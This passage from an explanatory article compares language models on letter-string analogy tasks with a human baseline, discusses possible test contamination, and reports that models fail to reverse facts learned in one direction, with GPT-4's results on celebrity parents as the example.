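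| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% |
| People, in Webb's study | – | 51.5% |

So the failures of 2023 and 2024 did not reflect a permanent limit of language models. GPT-5.4, which isn't OpenAI's newest model, made hardly any mistakes. Four of the five models beat the human score on the harder problems. However, that score came from online participants who earned $3 for at most ten minutes' work, and people with more time and practice would probably do better.

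The weaker models often failed at a task in which one letter of a sequence is wrong and the solver has to replace it. With steps of two letters, Kimi K3 got 48% of these right, GLM-5.3 got 7% and Qwen3.8-27B got 3%. Yet Qwen3.8-27B averaged about 75% on the other five tasks, so its overall score was a poor guide to how it would do on any one task.

Contamination may have raised some of these scores, because Long and colleagues tested only one shuffled alphabet, and that alphabet and similar problems have been online for years. A test with a newly shuffled alphabet would be easy to run, and GPT-5.4 would probably do as well on it, given how well OpenAI's later models do on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Letter problems also test order more than meaning. Long and colleagues did not repeat the story problems, which are closer to semantic relations.

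### Relations that models still get wrong

Few recent tests separate one semantic relation from another. The test that used pairs of dictionary definitions is an exception, and about half of the models in it did no better than chance. This is surprising given the near-human scores on Winograd sentences. It may be partly because a Winograd sentence describes a familiar situation and offers two possible answers, while a pair of definitions gives the solver no situation to picture.

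A language model may also learn a fact in one direction and be unable to use it in the other, whereas a program can follow the WordNet link between "dog" and "animal" both ways. When Lukas Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 in 2023 to name the parents of celebrities, it was right 79% of the time. When they gave it a parent's name and asked for the celebrity, it was right 33% of the time. The web contains many more sentences that start with the celebrity, so the model had seen most of these facts in only one order. Newer models may do better, and even GPT-4 could usually reverse a fact when the user put it in the prompt.
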